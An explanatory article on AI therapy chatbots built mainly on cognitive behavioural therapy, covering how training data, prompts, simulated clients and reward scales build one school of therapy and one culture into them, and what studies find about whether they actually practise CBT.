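# How AI Therapy Systems Built on One School of Therapy Generalise Across Cultures and Clinical Theories

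## What is an AI therapy system built on one school of therapy?

An AI therapy system is software that holds a conversation meant to relieve psychological distress. Some systems follow scripts that clinicians wrote. Others run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Most systems that researchers have studied draw on a single school of therapy, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which treats distress by changing unhelpful thoughts and behaviour.

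A client may differ from the people the builders had in mind by coming from another culture, or by having a problem that another school of therapy would explain and treat differently. A system may work well for clients who differ in one of these ways but badly for those who differ in the other.

### The main schools of therapy

A school of therapy combines a theory of what causes distress with techniques that follow from it. The theory shapes the case formulation, which is a therapist's working explanation of what causes a client's problem and keeps it going, so therapists from different schools can hear the same story and try to change different things. Suppose a 24-year-old woman has turned down a job her parents arranged. Since then she has slept badly, felt guilty and ignored calls from home.

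A psychodynamic therapist, working in the tradition Freud began, would look for feelings and conflicts the client is only partly aware of, many of them rooted in early relationships. The therapist would also watch for patterns that recur in the client's life, including in her behaviour in sessions. The client might come to see that refusing anyone has always felt to her like losing them.

Behavioural therapists regard much distress as learned behaviour that continues because of its consequences. If a client avoids phone calls, for example, each unanswered call brings her relief, and that relief makes the next call harder to answer. The therapist would plan small steps towards answering the phone again and schedule activities she used to enjoy.

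CBT keeps these methods and adds the claim that people react to their interpretation of an event, and that people with depression or anxiety often interpret events as worse than the facts support. A CBT therapist would ask what goes through her mind when the phone rings and help her test that thought.

Humanistic therapists assume that people tend to grow when someone listens to them with empathy, acceptance and honesty. In person-centred therapy, which Carl Rogers founded, the therapist gives little advice and mostly reflects back what the client seems to feel.

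Systemic therapists, who often work with whole families, see the problem as a pattern in how people interact. They would want the parents in the room, or at least in the conversation, and ask what each family member does when another goes quiet.

Acceptance-based therapies, such as acceptance and commitment therapy, grew out of CBT, and many writers call them its "third wave". The client practises noticing the guilty thought, letting it be there, and acting on what matters to her anyway. The therapist does not dispute the thought.

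### Cognitive restructuring, step by step

The CBT technique that chatbots most visibly borrow is cognitive restructuring: identifying a distressing thought, weighing the evidence for it and forming a more balanced one. With the same client, on a phone, it might go like this:

1. The system asks what happened and how she feels. She types that her mother rang, that she did not pick up, and that her guilt is 80 out of 100.
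2. It asks what went through her mind. She writes that she has ruined things with her parents for good.
3. It asks what supports that thought. Her father has not written for two weeks.
4. It asks what counts against it. Her mother keeps ringing, and her parents came round within a year when her brother moved abroad.
5. It asks for a version of the thought that fits all of this. She writes that her parents are hurt, and that they have been hurt before and stayed close.
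6. She rates her guilt again, now at 50, and agrees to call her mother on Sunday.

The exchange is based on the assumption that her thought is what needs to change. A family therapist might object on theoretical grounds that the problem is how three people handle a disagreement, and that rewording one person's thought won't change that. There is also a cultural objection. In a community where a daughter's work is properly a family decision, her guilt may accurately reflect an obligation, and she may find an invitation to weigh the evidence irrelevant.

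### Why builders started with CBT

The first well-known chatbot of this kind was ELIZA, which was unrelated to CBT. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it in the 1960s. The program picked keywords out of a sentence and turned them into questions, so if a user mentioned their mother, it asked to hear more about her. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts that ELIZA's style has been compared to that of a therapist in Rogers's tradition, and that Weizenbaum was surprised to find that users took comfort from it.

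Reflecting keywords doesn't guide a user towards any particular goal, however, and the companies that later set out to treat depression and anxiety needed a course of treatment. CBT suited them because its manuals set out what a therapist should do in each session, and a programmer can turn a manual into a decision tree. Its exercises are also short and structured enough to do on a phone in a few minutes. CBT had already been tested in a very large number of trials, many of them on depression and anxiety, so a company could point to a record of success before running its own. Campbell reviewed therapy chatbots for the American Psychoanalytic Association in *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* and noted that most of those that researchers had studied ran on CBT scripts.

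These are good reasons for a builder to choose a therapy but weaker reasons for a particular client to use it, because they concern how well the therapy suits software and how often researchers have tested it.

Language models have since reduced the need for decision trees, and a developer can now ask a model for a psychodynamic interpretation as easily as for a thought exercise. CBT still leads, however. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) lists a selection of recent academic prototypes. Some only administer symptom questionnaires or offer general emotional support, but all those that deliver a named therapy deliver CBT or third-wave CBT.

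### Three kinds of system

The first of these systems were scripted chatbots. The best known was Woebot, which launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). Im and Woo, in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, describe such systems as safe and consistent but limited in their ability to adapt to a person. They say Woebot matched patterns in a user's message and selected the most relevant reply from a stock that therapists had approved. A typical session lasted five to ten minutes. It began with a mood check, followed by a guided CBT conversation, according to *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a trial whose participants used the app for eight weeks.

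Woebot no longer exists as an app. Its maker announced that it would retire the app on 30 June 2025. Golden and Aboujaoude link the closure to regulatory uncertainty and a wider preference for systems that generate their own replies.

Wysa, the other early example, is still running. Earlier versions estimated the mood and intention behind a message and chose a reply from a large database, which made Wysa somewhat more flexible than Woebot. The company now describes its product as "Generative AI technology in a deterministic framework", meaning that a language model works inside fixed rules, so the system is no longer purely scripted. O'Hare, in *Wysa and Imperial to test AI mental health tool for girls*, reported that it had more than seven million users in 105 countries.

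A second way to build a system is to give a general language model a therapy prompt, which is a set of written instructions that it receives before the user's first message. The prompt might tell the model to act as a CBT therapist, ask one question at a time and help the user weigh the evidence for a troubling thought. The model itself is not changed. Writing a prompt takes minutes and requires no clinical training, so there are many such systems. One character on the entertainment site Character.ai is called "Licensed CBT Therapist", though no software holds a therapist's licence, and has reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats.

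Fine-tuning goes further than prompting. Developers continue a model's training on therapy dialogues, which changes the numerical settings that determine its replies. They can adjust all of these settings or train only a small add-on, which takes less computing power. Academic teams favour fine-tuning. In *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 counselling systems and found that 18 used fine-tuned or otherwise adapted models. One of them, CBT-LLM, is built on the Chinese model Baichuan-7B. Nearly all of the 18 also used elaborate prompts.

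Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions*, warn that fine-tuning can make a model less flexible, amplify biases in the training dialogues and lower performance in situations unlike those dialogues. Fine-tuning that improves a model's CBT with one kind of client may therefore make it worse with others, including clients the builders did not foresee.

### How many people use AI for emotional support

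Many people use none of these systems and instead type their troubles into a general assistant such as ChatGPT, without a therapy prompt or a named school of therapy. Surveys usually count them together with users of dedicated systems, so the figures cover more than AI therapy in the strict sense.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people. Among adults under 30 in the same survey, the share is one in five. A RAND Corporation study found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026).

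*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest academic comparison between countries of how many people have used AI chatbots for emotional support. It reports a November 2025 survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, 28.9% of whom had done so. The share was 59.0% in the United Kingdom, 49.0% in Spain, 31.5% in the United States, 29.2% in Italy, 24.6% in Germany, 20.8% in the Netherlands and 20.2% in France.

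The national figures are not reliable enough to conclude that 59% of British adults confide in a chatbot. This survey and Pew's took place three months apart, yet one result for the United States is about three times the other. That difference is larger than the one between the United States and any of the four countries with lower rates. Amat-Lefort and colleagues recruited from a commercial online panel, sorted people into users and non-users with a single question, and defined emotional support broadly enough to include personal reflection. When 731 of the users shared their latest support-seeking message, only 36.5% of the messages concerned mental wellbeing or relationships. Many of the others were about physical health or work, or were filler.

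All seven countries are also Western, a limit the authors acknowledge. Evidence from elsewhere is thinner and comes mostly from industry. Daily Tribune's *More Filipinos turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports a survey by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos, which found that 29% of Filipinos regularly use AI to manage their mental health, against an international average of 21%. A third of the Filipino users said they had felt uneasy after receiving AI guidance, and a quarter reported recommendations that led to harmful behaviour. These percentages cannot be compared directly with those from the seven-country survey, which asked a different question, but they suggest that heavy use is not limited to the West.

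### What "culture" means

Culture here means the learned meanings, values and habits that a group of people shares and uses to make sense of life. The parts that matter most for therapy are beliefs about what counts as illness, who may hear about it and what a helper should do. Groups have their own idioms of distress, which are shared ways of expressing suffering. For example, a depressed person may talk mainly about headaches and tiredness. People also bring an explanatory model, their own account of what the problem is, what caused it and what should help.

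*AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026), a review from an African standpoint, argues that chatbot development has largely followed Western ideas of knowledge, which leave out resources such as communal support, local healing practices and *ubuntu*, an ethic in which a person is a person through other people. *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) criticises training data and design assumptions on similar grounds.

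A country is only a rough stand-in for a culture. Wysa already offered Hindi and Marathi and worked with public health programmes in India when it joined a £5.3 million project to adapt its system for adolescent girls in rural India. These girls have less autonomy, less access to phones and lower literacy than many other users, and their families may decide whether they can seek help. Some of these barriers have more to do with money and schooling than with culture, which is one reason the project begins by mapping them. Whatever the cause, a system that suits a student in Mumbai may not suit a village girl of the same age who speaks the same language.

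In the seven-country survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, country accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variation in users' attitudes to AI support that remained after adjusting for age, social standing, religion and other personal characteristics. The percentages alone do not establish the researchers' conclusion that demographics matter more than country, because the rest of the variation includes every unmeasured difference between individuals, and the seven countries were fairly similar, which limits how large national differences could be. But users within each country clearly disagreed a great deal.

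### Two kinds of generalisation

Cultural generalisation is how far a system's benefits and safety hold for people from cultures other than those in which its builders developed and tested it. Theoretical generalisation is how far a system helps when another school of therapy would understand and treat the problem or client differently. A system can generalise in one of these ways without generalising in the other, as the table shows. The left column describes real products, and the right column describes possible ones.

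| | One school of therapy | Several schools of therapy |
|---|---|---|
| One culture | Woebot in its first trial: CBT for American college students | A system that moves between CBT, person-centred and family methods, with only American dialogues and test clients behind it |
| Many cultures | Wysa: techniques drawn mainly from CBT, offered in ten languages | A system that fits its method to the problem and has proved helpful and safe in several cultures |

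Wysa is in the table because of its reach, which is easier to extend than its benefits. In December 2025, Wysa (2025) added French, German, Italian, Arabic, Japanese and Brazilian Portuguese to the four languages it already supported, and presented the result as culturally relevant support. Translation leaves the exercises the same, and only evidence from Arabic or Japanese speakers can show whether the exercises help them as much. Separate CBT chatbots that researchers have tested in other countries, such as XiaoE in China and Fido in Poland, also widen the range of clients while teaching similar techniques.

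Culture and clinical theory are not wholly independent axes, because theories of therapy have cultural histories. Adding family therapy to an American system might help the woman who turned down the job, if the problem lies in her relationship with her parents, but it might also bring in an American view of how much a grown daughter owes them.

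## How do one therapy and one culture get into a model?

A therapy and a culture enter an AI therapy system at several points, and builders make a deliberate choice at only some of them. Someone building a CBT chatbot chooses CBT when writing its instructions, but may give little thought to the text the underlying model learned from, the invented clients it practises on, or the scale used to rate its replies. All of these bring in assumptions about what distress is and what helps.

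### The base model's training text

Most builders start from a base model, a general language model that a company such as OpenAI or Alibaba has trained on a large body of text. If most of the writing about anxiety in that text recommends CBT, the model will tend to recommend it too.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) measured this default by sending case descriptions to 41 models from eight developers, without a therapy prompt, and asking what they would recommend. CBT was among the recommendations in 92.5% of answers about generalised anxiety and 92.1% of answers about social anxiety. For borderline personality disorder, however, 98.5% of answers recommended dialectical behaviour therapy, a relative of CBT that teaches people to manage intense emotions. The answers converged more on a single therapy for each disorder than on a single drug. Across 17 disorders,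 the most common therapy appeared in a median of 84% of answers and the most common drug in 60%.

This default may be reasonable, since CBT has a good record in trials for anxiety. Flathers and colleagues recognised that a model might name a treatment only because it is common in the training text, so they also asked 29 of the models to rate a list of 69 therapy options for each case. The models generally gave high ratings to the treatments they recommended often, so they are fairly consistent. But the ratings depend on the same training text as the recommendations, so they cannot show whether that text represents the alternatives fairly.

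The mix of languages in the training text matters too. In *Psyche-R1*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave several models multiple-choice questions from China's national examination for psychological counsellors. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, answered 50.0% correctly, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 57.9%. They suggest that the American models had seen too little Chinese text. That can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, also an American model, scored 61.3%. The examination also tests knowledge more than skill with clients. Still, a small model doing better than a leading one is some evidence that the origin of the training text affects what a model knows about counselling.

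### Therapy dialogues for fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a model need therapy dialogues, but real ones are hard to get. Privacy laws in Europe and the United States restrict the sharing of clinical records, as Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems*. Many teams therefore use synthetic dialogues, in which a language model writes both the client's and the therapist's lines.

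A recent example is StratCBT, a set of 9,688 synthetic English dialogues described in *Steering the Compass* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built it from 23 real sessions, an average of more than 400 dialogues per session. The real sessions came from CheeseBurger Therapy, a public website where peer counsellors with 15 to 20 hours of training guide people through CBT exercises. For each new dialogue, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a client description, instructions for running a CBT session and the most similar real session as an example.

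The synthetic dialogues take in assumptions from two sources. They can repeat patterns from the 23 sessions thousands of times, and Gemini fills in whatever the instructions leave open with its own defaults for how therapists and clients talk. The defaults of a general model can therefore enter twice, once through the base model and again through the dialogues used to specialise it.

Outsiders often cannot check any of this. Cho and colleagues reviewed 20 counselling systems and found that the developers rarely disclosed where their training data came from or how people had labelled it.

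### The prompt and the permitted techniques

Of the 20 systems in the same review, 18 used prompts that gave the model a persona, or character to play. One of them, HoMemeTown Dr. CareSam, runs on GPT-4 without fine-tuning, so it differs from ordinary GPT-4 only through its prompts and the material they bring in.

A persona implies a kind of helper, such as a professional, a friend or an elder. It usually also implies a private conversation between two people, which excludes the parents of the woman who turned down the job. If the prompt then asks for cognitive restructuring, it also implies that the problem is in the client's thinking.

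Some builders go further and give the model a fixed list of techniques. In StratCBT, every therapist reply belongs to one of eight strategies:

- Listening
- Guidance
- Modeling, which sorts an experience into events, thoughts, feelings and behaviours
- Story-telling
- Cognitive Reframing
- New Thoughts
- Wrap Up
- Others

Before each reply, one model chooses a strategy from the list. A second model then receives that strategy's definition and writes the reply.

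The list has advantages. Without fine-tuning, the models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to choose Cognitive Reframing and New Thoughts too often and to neglect the circumstances behind the client's feelings. Fine-tuning on StratCBT made them better at choosing Listening and Guidance, so the resulting system delivers CBT more patiently. But the list has no strategy for involving a relative, or for pointing out that the client has felt this way with other people before, and training a model to choose from the list won't add one. Such replies could only be labelled "Others".

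### Simulated clients

A simulated client is a language model that plays a client so that developers can train or test a system without involving real people. In StratCBT, the simulated client's problem comes from CBT.

Wang and colleagues began with 9,688 negative statements from an earlier dataset. Each had a label for its cognitive distortion (a typical error in thinking, such as treating one failure as proof of total failure) and several rewritten, more helpful thoughts. GPT-4o picked the best rewrite, then invented events, feelings and behaviour to fit the negative statement. The dialogue then leads the client from the negative thought to the chosen rewrite.

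The researchers built each client around a problem that CBT treats. Every client in the dataset has a distorted thought, and the dataset already contains a better one to replace it. It therefore cannot include a client whose guilt accurately reflects an obligation to her parents. It also cannot include a client who is distressed mainly because three people in a family have stopped talking to each other, unless the conversation turns that into a thought to correct. A system trained only on these clients has no examples in which challenging the thought is the wrong response.

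The same problem can affect testing. Wang and colleagues tested their system on 20 client profiles from another dataset, with GPT-4o playing the clients. Each profile included a core belief, the CBT term for a deep, general conviction about oneself. After a session with a model fine-tuned on StratCBT, the clients' average score for positive emotions rose from 2.04 to 3.10, and their average score for negative emotions fell from 3.49 to 1.97. These results show that the system can run a CBT session with a client designed around CBT concepts, but they provide little evidence about how it would work with clients whose distress is structured differently.

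Simulated clients can be based more firmly on real people. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people who had recently had a mental disorder and turned 150 of them into profiles for GPT-5 to play. Of the 150, 31% were Asian and 29% were Black, but each profile recorded ratings of only five qualities of a therapist: empathy, active listening, trust, support for self-motivated change, and respect for the patient's autonomy. Someone who mainly wanted firm advice, or a solution the family could accept, could not record that preference. Ethnically diverse profiles don't help much if they all come from a questionnaire based on one tradition of therapy.

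### Scores and rewards

Developers can train a model further by rewarding good replies. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same message and a judge scores them. Training then makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The judge is often another language model, called an LLM judge.

For CBT, the judge usually scores dialogues on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which experts developed to assess how competently a therapist conducts CBT. The scale covers general skills, such as understanding the client, and skills specific to CBT. Wang and colleagues chose three criteria of each kind when they used GPT-4o to grade their dialogues.

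A constructed example shows how such a scale can remove a kind of reply that no one set out to remove. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real system. Suppose the woman who turned down the job writes that she has ruined things with her parents for good, and the model produces two candidate replies:

- The family-centred reply asks who usually speaks first after a quarrel at home, and whether an aunt or her brother could help the family start talking again.
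- The thought-challenging reply asks what evidence she has that the damage is permanent, and what evidence she has against it.

The judge gives each reply two scores out of ten, and each score makes up half of the reward. One is for the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. The other is for competence in CBT.

| | Alliance | CBT competence | Reward |
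|---|---|---|---|
| Family-centred reply | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Thought-challenging reply | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The average reward is 6, so training makes the thought-challenging reply more likely and the family-centred reply less likely. After thousands of similar comparisons, the model will rarely produce a family-centred reply, even though no rule forbids one and the family-centred reply scored higher on alliance.

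Reducing the weight of the CBT scale changes which reply wins only if the weight falls below one sixth. If *w* is the share of the reward that comes from CBT competence, the family-centred reply earns 7 − 4*w* and the thought-challenging reply earns 6 + 2*w*, so the thought-challenging reply still wins when *w* is 20%. Replacing the CBT scale with a family therapist's scale could also change the result. If the new scale gave the family-centred reply 8 and the thought-challenging reply 3, and made up half the reward, the rewards would be 7.5 and 4.5.

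Researchers already train models in roughly this way. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes an LLM judge that scores dialogues for safety and for fidelity to CBT, meaning how closely they follow its methods. Using these scores as rewards raises the model's CBT scores without adding risk. The researchers checked the judge against 116 dialogues annotated by experts, and they list the focus on CBT as a limitation. Such checks are useful for testing whether the judge applies the scale as a human expert would, but they don't test whether the scale suits the client.

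Beikzadeh and colleagues provide direct evidence that the choice of criteria changes the model. They trained versions of the same small model on different rewards and had GPT-5, playing the surveyed patients, compare the replies. The version trained on empathy alone won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but only 47.8% on safety. A version trained on both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. The study shows that a quality left out of the reward can suffer, but it does not confirm the constructed example because it did not include a CBT scale or a family-therapy scale.

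There is also no agreed standard of a good reply for the judge to copy. Clinicians in the same study compared pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them. They generally favoured the trained model, but their agreement on which reply was better overall was barely above chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.048, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A scale makes the scores more consistent partly because it fixes in advance what counts as a better reply, which these clinicians disagreed about.

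The criteria also carry cultural assumptions. A reward for patient autonomy favours replies that treat the job decision as the woman's own rather than her family's. Beikzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their work covers English text from Western settings, and that other cultures would need their own criteria and preference data.

### Chinese systems

A model can carry the assumptions of a single non-Western culture. Dai and colleagues built Psyche-R1 on Qwen2.5-7B and took its specialist training material almost entirely from Chinese sources. They collected psychology textbooks and course materials, question banks from Chinese educational websites, and exchanges from Chinese online communities where people ask for psychological help. They filled gaps with material written by a larger Qwen model.

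Their data cleaning introduced an assumption about what counts as help. They used language models to remove replies from the online exchanges that lacked substantive advice, such as "Everything will get better" in response to someone who was anxious and could not sleep. The models then rewrote the remaining 73,000 dialogues to add warmth and concrete coping steps. Few people would miss that reply, but a person-centred therapist might also withhold advice on purpose, and the filter could remove those replies too.

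In the reinforcement-learning stage, Psyche-R1 was rewarded for matching an answer key to psychology questions, including 8,000 from a Chinese examination dataset. It earned a full point for a correct answer and part of a point for an incomplete one, and lost a point for a wrong one. It scored 74.4% on the national counsellor examination, slightly above the 73.0% of DeepSeek-R1, a general Chinese model nearly a hundred times its size. Dai and colleagues say that Psyche-R1's empathetic reasoning involves cultural norms that may not transfer to other languages, and they regard this as a necessary step towards a system that works in China.

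Training a model on Chinese data does not give it a Chinese theory of therapy. Psyche-R1's textbooks cover standard fields such as cognitive and social psychology, and CBT-LLM trains a Chinese model on 22,327 Chinese exchanges that follow CBT. CBT-LLM's replies are in Chinese but still focus on finding the problem in the user's thoughts.

### How concentrated the field is

*A Survey of Large Language Models in Psychotherapy* (Na, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of research practice and covers 69 studies. Most of the text they used was in English. Only 32.8% of the studies used any theory of psychotherapy, mostly CBT, and humanistic therapy was particularly rare.

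The 33 studies that dealt with assessment partly explain the low share, because tasks such as spotting signs of depression in social media posts don't require a theory of treatment. But when a system gives help without a named theory, the base model's defaults determine what kind of help it gives. About 77% of the studies relied on prompting and about 74% used commercial models, so the training choices of a few companies affect much of the field.

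*PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the datasets that developers use to train and test counselling models. The table below shows the datasets, including the paper's own, for which it gives the number of therapy schools.

| Dataset | Dialogues or cases | Schools of therapy |
|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | 31,577 | 1 |
| PsyDTCorpus | 4,760 | 1 |
| CPsyCoun | 3,084 | 7 |
| PsyDial | 2,382 | 3 |
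| MusPsy | 1,400 | 1 |
| SimPsyDial | 1,000 | 3 |
| PsychEval | 369 | 5 |

About 85% of these dialogues and cases come from datasets that cover a single school of therapy. CACTUS, a set of English CBT dialogues, accounts for most of that share. Without it, the share falls to just under half. Some datasets cover several schools, but they are much smaller than CACTUS.

A newer comparison by Wang and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Of the 12 datasets they list, four follow CBT, three follow motivational interviewing, a method that helps people work through mixed feelings about changing a habit, and five offer general counselling or emotional support. The CBT datasets contain 64,892 dialogues and the motivational interviewing datasets contain 432. Many of the CBT dialogues are short, but CBT still accounts for about 97% of the messages in these seven datasets. The list is not exhaustive,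 because the researchers chose datasets to compare with a CBT dataset of their own. Seven of the 12 datasets are in English, four are in Chinese and one is bilingual.

Clinical datasets have a similar geographic distribution. Mandal and colleagues list 89 datasets from real clinical settings, of which 37 come from the United States and 17 from China. None comes from India or any African country. Most are for detecting disorders from speech, video or brain recordings, so they have little direct influence on what a chatbot says. They matter more for systems that first try to identify a user's disorder.

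New work is not clearly moving away from CBT. *DMT-CBT* (2026) adds another synthetic CBT dataset, this one covering therapy over several sessions. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, found CBT in the "overwhelming majority" of chatbots, though this may overstate CBT's share because those reviews often counted the same studies.

### How evidence and design reinforce each other

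This concentration may arise partly because evidence and design influence each other. *Recentring young people in AI for mental health support* (Sangha, Partridge and Raeside, 2026) proposes an evidence-design feedback loop for people aged 10 to 24. In this loop, research leaves young people out, so developers build tools on evidence that does not reflect them. Young people then use the tools less, and researchers again have little to learn from them. The links in the loop are hypotheses that the authors drew from existing literature and did not test.

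The idea extends to schools of therapy, though this goes beyond what Sangha and colleagues proposed. Builders choose CBT partly for its record in trials, which leaves researchers and reviewers with mostly CBT chatbots to evaluate. Their favourable results give the next builder another reason to choose CBT. None of this requires anyone to compare CBT with another school.

*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a recent meta-analysis, set out to assess CBT chatbots separately from other kinds. It found significant short-term relief of depression and anxiety, but the long-term effects were fragile. It recommends that future systems use language models, provided they "strictly adhere" to clinical safety and CBT frameworks. The results support further work on CBT chatbots but can't support a preference for CBT over other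 schools, because the analysis covered only CBT chatbots.

Culture may enter the loop in two ways. First, the evidence was narrow from the start, according to Onah (2024), a practitioner who notes in *Dealing with Bias in Artificial Intelligence Driven Psychotherapy Tools* that therapists developed CBT mainly with White, well-educated clients. Second, the evidence may narrow further when it comes from users who stay with a system. Sangha and colleagues cite a study in which chatbot users from India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand preferred solutions that promote family harmony. If training has made such solutions rare, some of these users may leave, and later studies of engaged users will include fewer people who wanted them.

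Researchers can weaken the loop by funding and testing other approaches, and some already recommend this. The review of reviews cites a recommendation to base chatbots on a wider range of theories. *TherapyGym* describes plans to move beyond CBT and English, but the first therapies it names are acceptance and commitment therapy and dialectical behaviour therapy, which both grew out of CBT.

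## Do these systems practise the therapy they are built on?

A developer can prompt a system to use CBT and fine-tune it on CBT dialogues, and the system may still do something else with clients. If a chatbot labelled as CBT mostly reassures people and asks them questions, a trial of it in Poland tests whether reassurance and questions help people there. The many earlier trials of CBT would have little bearing on the result.

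Scripted chatbots such as Woebot largely avoid departing from their intended therapy because their replies are approved in advance. A language model generates its replies during the session, so someone has to read the transcripts to find out what it did.

### Scoring whole sessions

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale has 11 items scored from 0 to 6, and a total of 40 out of 66 normally counts as competent.

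*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) used the scale to compare human counsellors with OpenAI's models of the time. Seven peer counsellors trained in CBT first spent more than a year improving a CBT prompt, testing it on their own problems in 109 sessions. The researchers then gave the prompted model the users' messages from 27 text sessions that human counsellors had already held with real users. Three clinical psychologists scored both versions of each session without knowing which was which.

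The model followed the procedure more closely than the humans did, setting a clearer agenda (3.2 against 2.4) and explaining more of the theory. But it scored lower for applying CBT (3.0 against 4.0), for collaboration (2.9 against 4.1) and for guided discovery (2.5 against 3.9), in which the therapist asks questions that let clients reach a conclusion themselves. With the woman who turned down the job, this would mean asking her what counts against the thought that she has ruined things for good. The model was more likely to lecture, for example by telling her that the thought was a distortion and supplying a better one.

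The model also missed cultural cues. When one user had panic attacks, the human counsellor asked about the history of the attacks and worked out that he had recently become a father and felt cultural expectations about that role. The model received his messages about the panic and the child but did not explore whether the two were connected. When a user from the Global South described family pressures, human counsellors acknowledged that upbringing can make some conversations hard, while the model tended to generalise.

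However, the design put the model at a disadvantage. The users had written their messages to a human counsellor, so the model's questions could not draw out anything new. That probably lowered its scores, especially for collaboration and guided discovery. The models are also old, so the result is best read as a record of what a carefully prompted GPT-4 could do.

A more recent study, *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, used live conversations. Arthur Herbener of Aarhus University and colleagues gave 65 young adults one session of CBT with a chatbot and compared its scores with those of human therapists in 18 earlier studies. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the participants were students with mild to moderate problems such as worry, perfectionism or fear of giving presentations. Each had 30 minutes with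 the chatbot, while a second model tracked the time and the conversation and signalled when the chatbot should move to the next phase.

The chatbot reached the threshold of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, against 40.3 for the human therapists, a small but statistically significant difference of about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = −0.30). The result depended heavily on which human studies Herbener and colleagues used for comparison. The chatbot scored almost the same as the therapists in the six high-quality studies (*d* = −0.08) and higher than those in the five medium-quality studies (*d* = 0.52). The raters were graduate students who knew they were scoring an AI, and no human therapist saw these clients.

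The scores for individual skills are more informative about fidelity than the total score. The chatbot beat the human therapists on general skills such as warmth and validation. It was weaker on the skills that distinguish CBT from a kind conversation: finding the client's key beliefs, guiding discovery and fitting the technique to the person. A system can therefore come close to the competence threshold for CBT partly through points that any supportive listener could earn.

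This seems to contradict Iftikhar and colleagues, whose model was good at structure and poor at rapport. The comparison groups may explain much of the difference. Peer counsellors who chat about their own lives are strong on rapport but weak on structure, while therapists in studies of CBT have more training in its techniques. Both studies found guided discovery weak. In an earlier study, *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), mental health professionals read 19 users' conversations with a GPT-4 chatbot. The chatbot kept to the core protocol, but it also slipped into giving advice, was excessively positive and misread some cues.

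### Counting what a model does in each turn

A session score may not show how the therapist spent the session. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro et al., 2026) instead labels every therapist turn by its function, using ten "moves" based on an existing inventory that covers several schools of therapy. Five licensed psychologists labelled 2,620 turns from human and AI sessions. On the human sessions, their average agreement was 0.63, where 1 is perfect. They agreed fairly well on what counts as a question (0.71) but poorly on what counts as a challenge to the client's thinking (0.34) or as support for change (0.19). A language model that agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other then labelled the remaining turns.

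The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra in two settings. In one, the model read a real session up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In the other, it led a whole session with a simulated client. The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models. A turn can contain more than one move.

| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing a human session | Models leading a session |
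|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry: asking for information or meaning | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Shared understanding: reflecting or validating | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
| Skill building: teaching or practising a skill | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Psychoeducation: explaining how a problem works | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Action planning: agreeing a concrete next step | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Challenge: testing a belief or habit | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
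| Interpretation: suggesting a hidden meaning or cause | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Goal setting: choosing what to work on | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Process alignment: checking how the work is going | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Support for change: building hope or readiness | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

When continuing the same sessions, the models asked questions more than twice as often as the human therapists. In one session, a client agreed to go back to a task he had been avoiding, setting pay rates at work. The therapist began an exercise in which the client pictured himself announcing the new rates. Of 18 replies the models wrote at that point, 16 only asked another question.

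When a therapist had led the session so far, the models taught or practised skills almost as often as the therapists did, but when the models led the session themselves, they hardly ever did so. According to Baldo and colleagues, a model will continue an exercise that a human has begun but will not start one. A test that gives a model part of a human session and scores its next reply can therefore make the model look more like a CBT therapist than it would be if it led the session itself.

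The instructions probably account for some of this. The therapist prompt did not mention CBT. It limited each turn to two sentences and one act, which could be a question, a reflection or a suggested focus. Teaching a skill was not among the options. The results therefore apply to models told to act as a therapist in general, and a model given detailed CBT instructions might behave differently.

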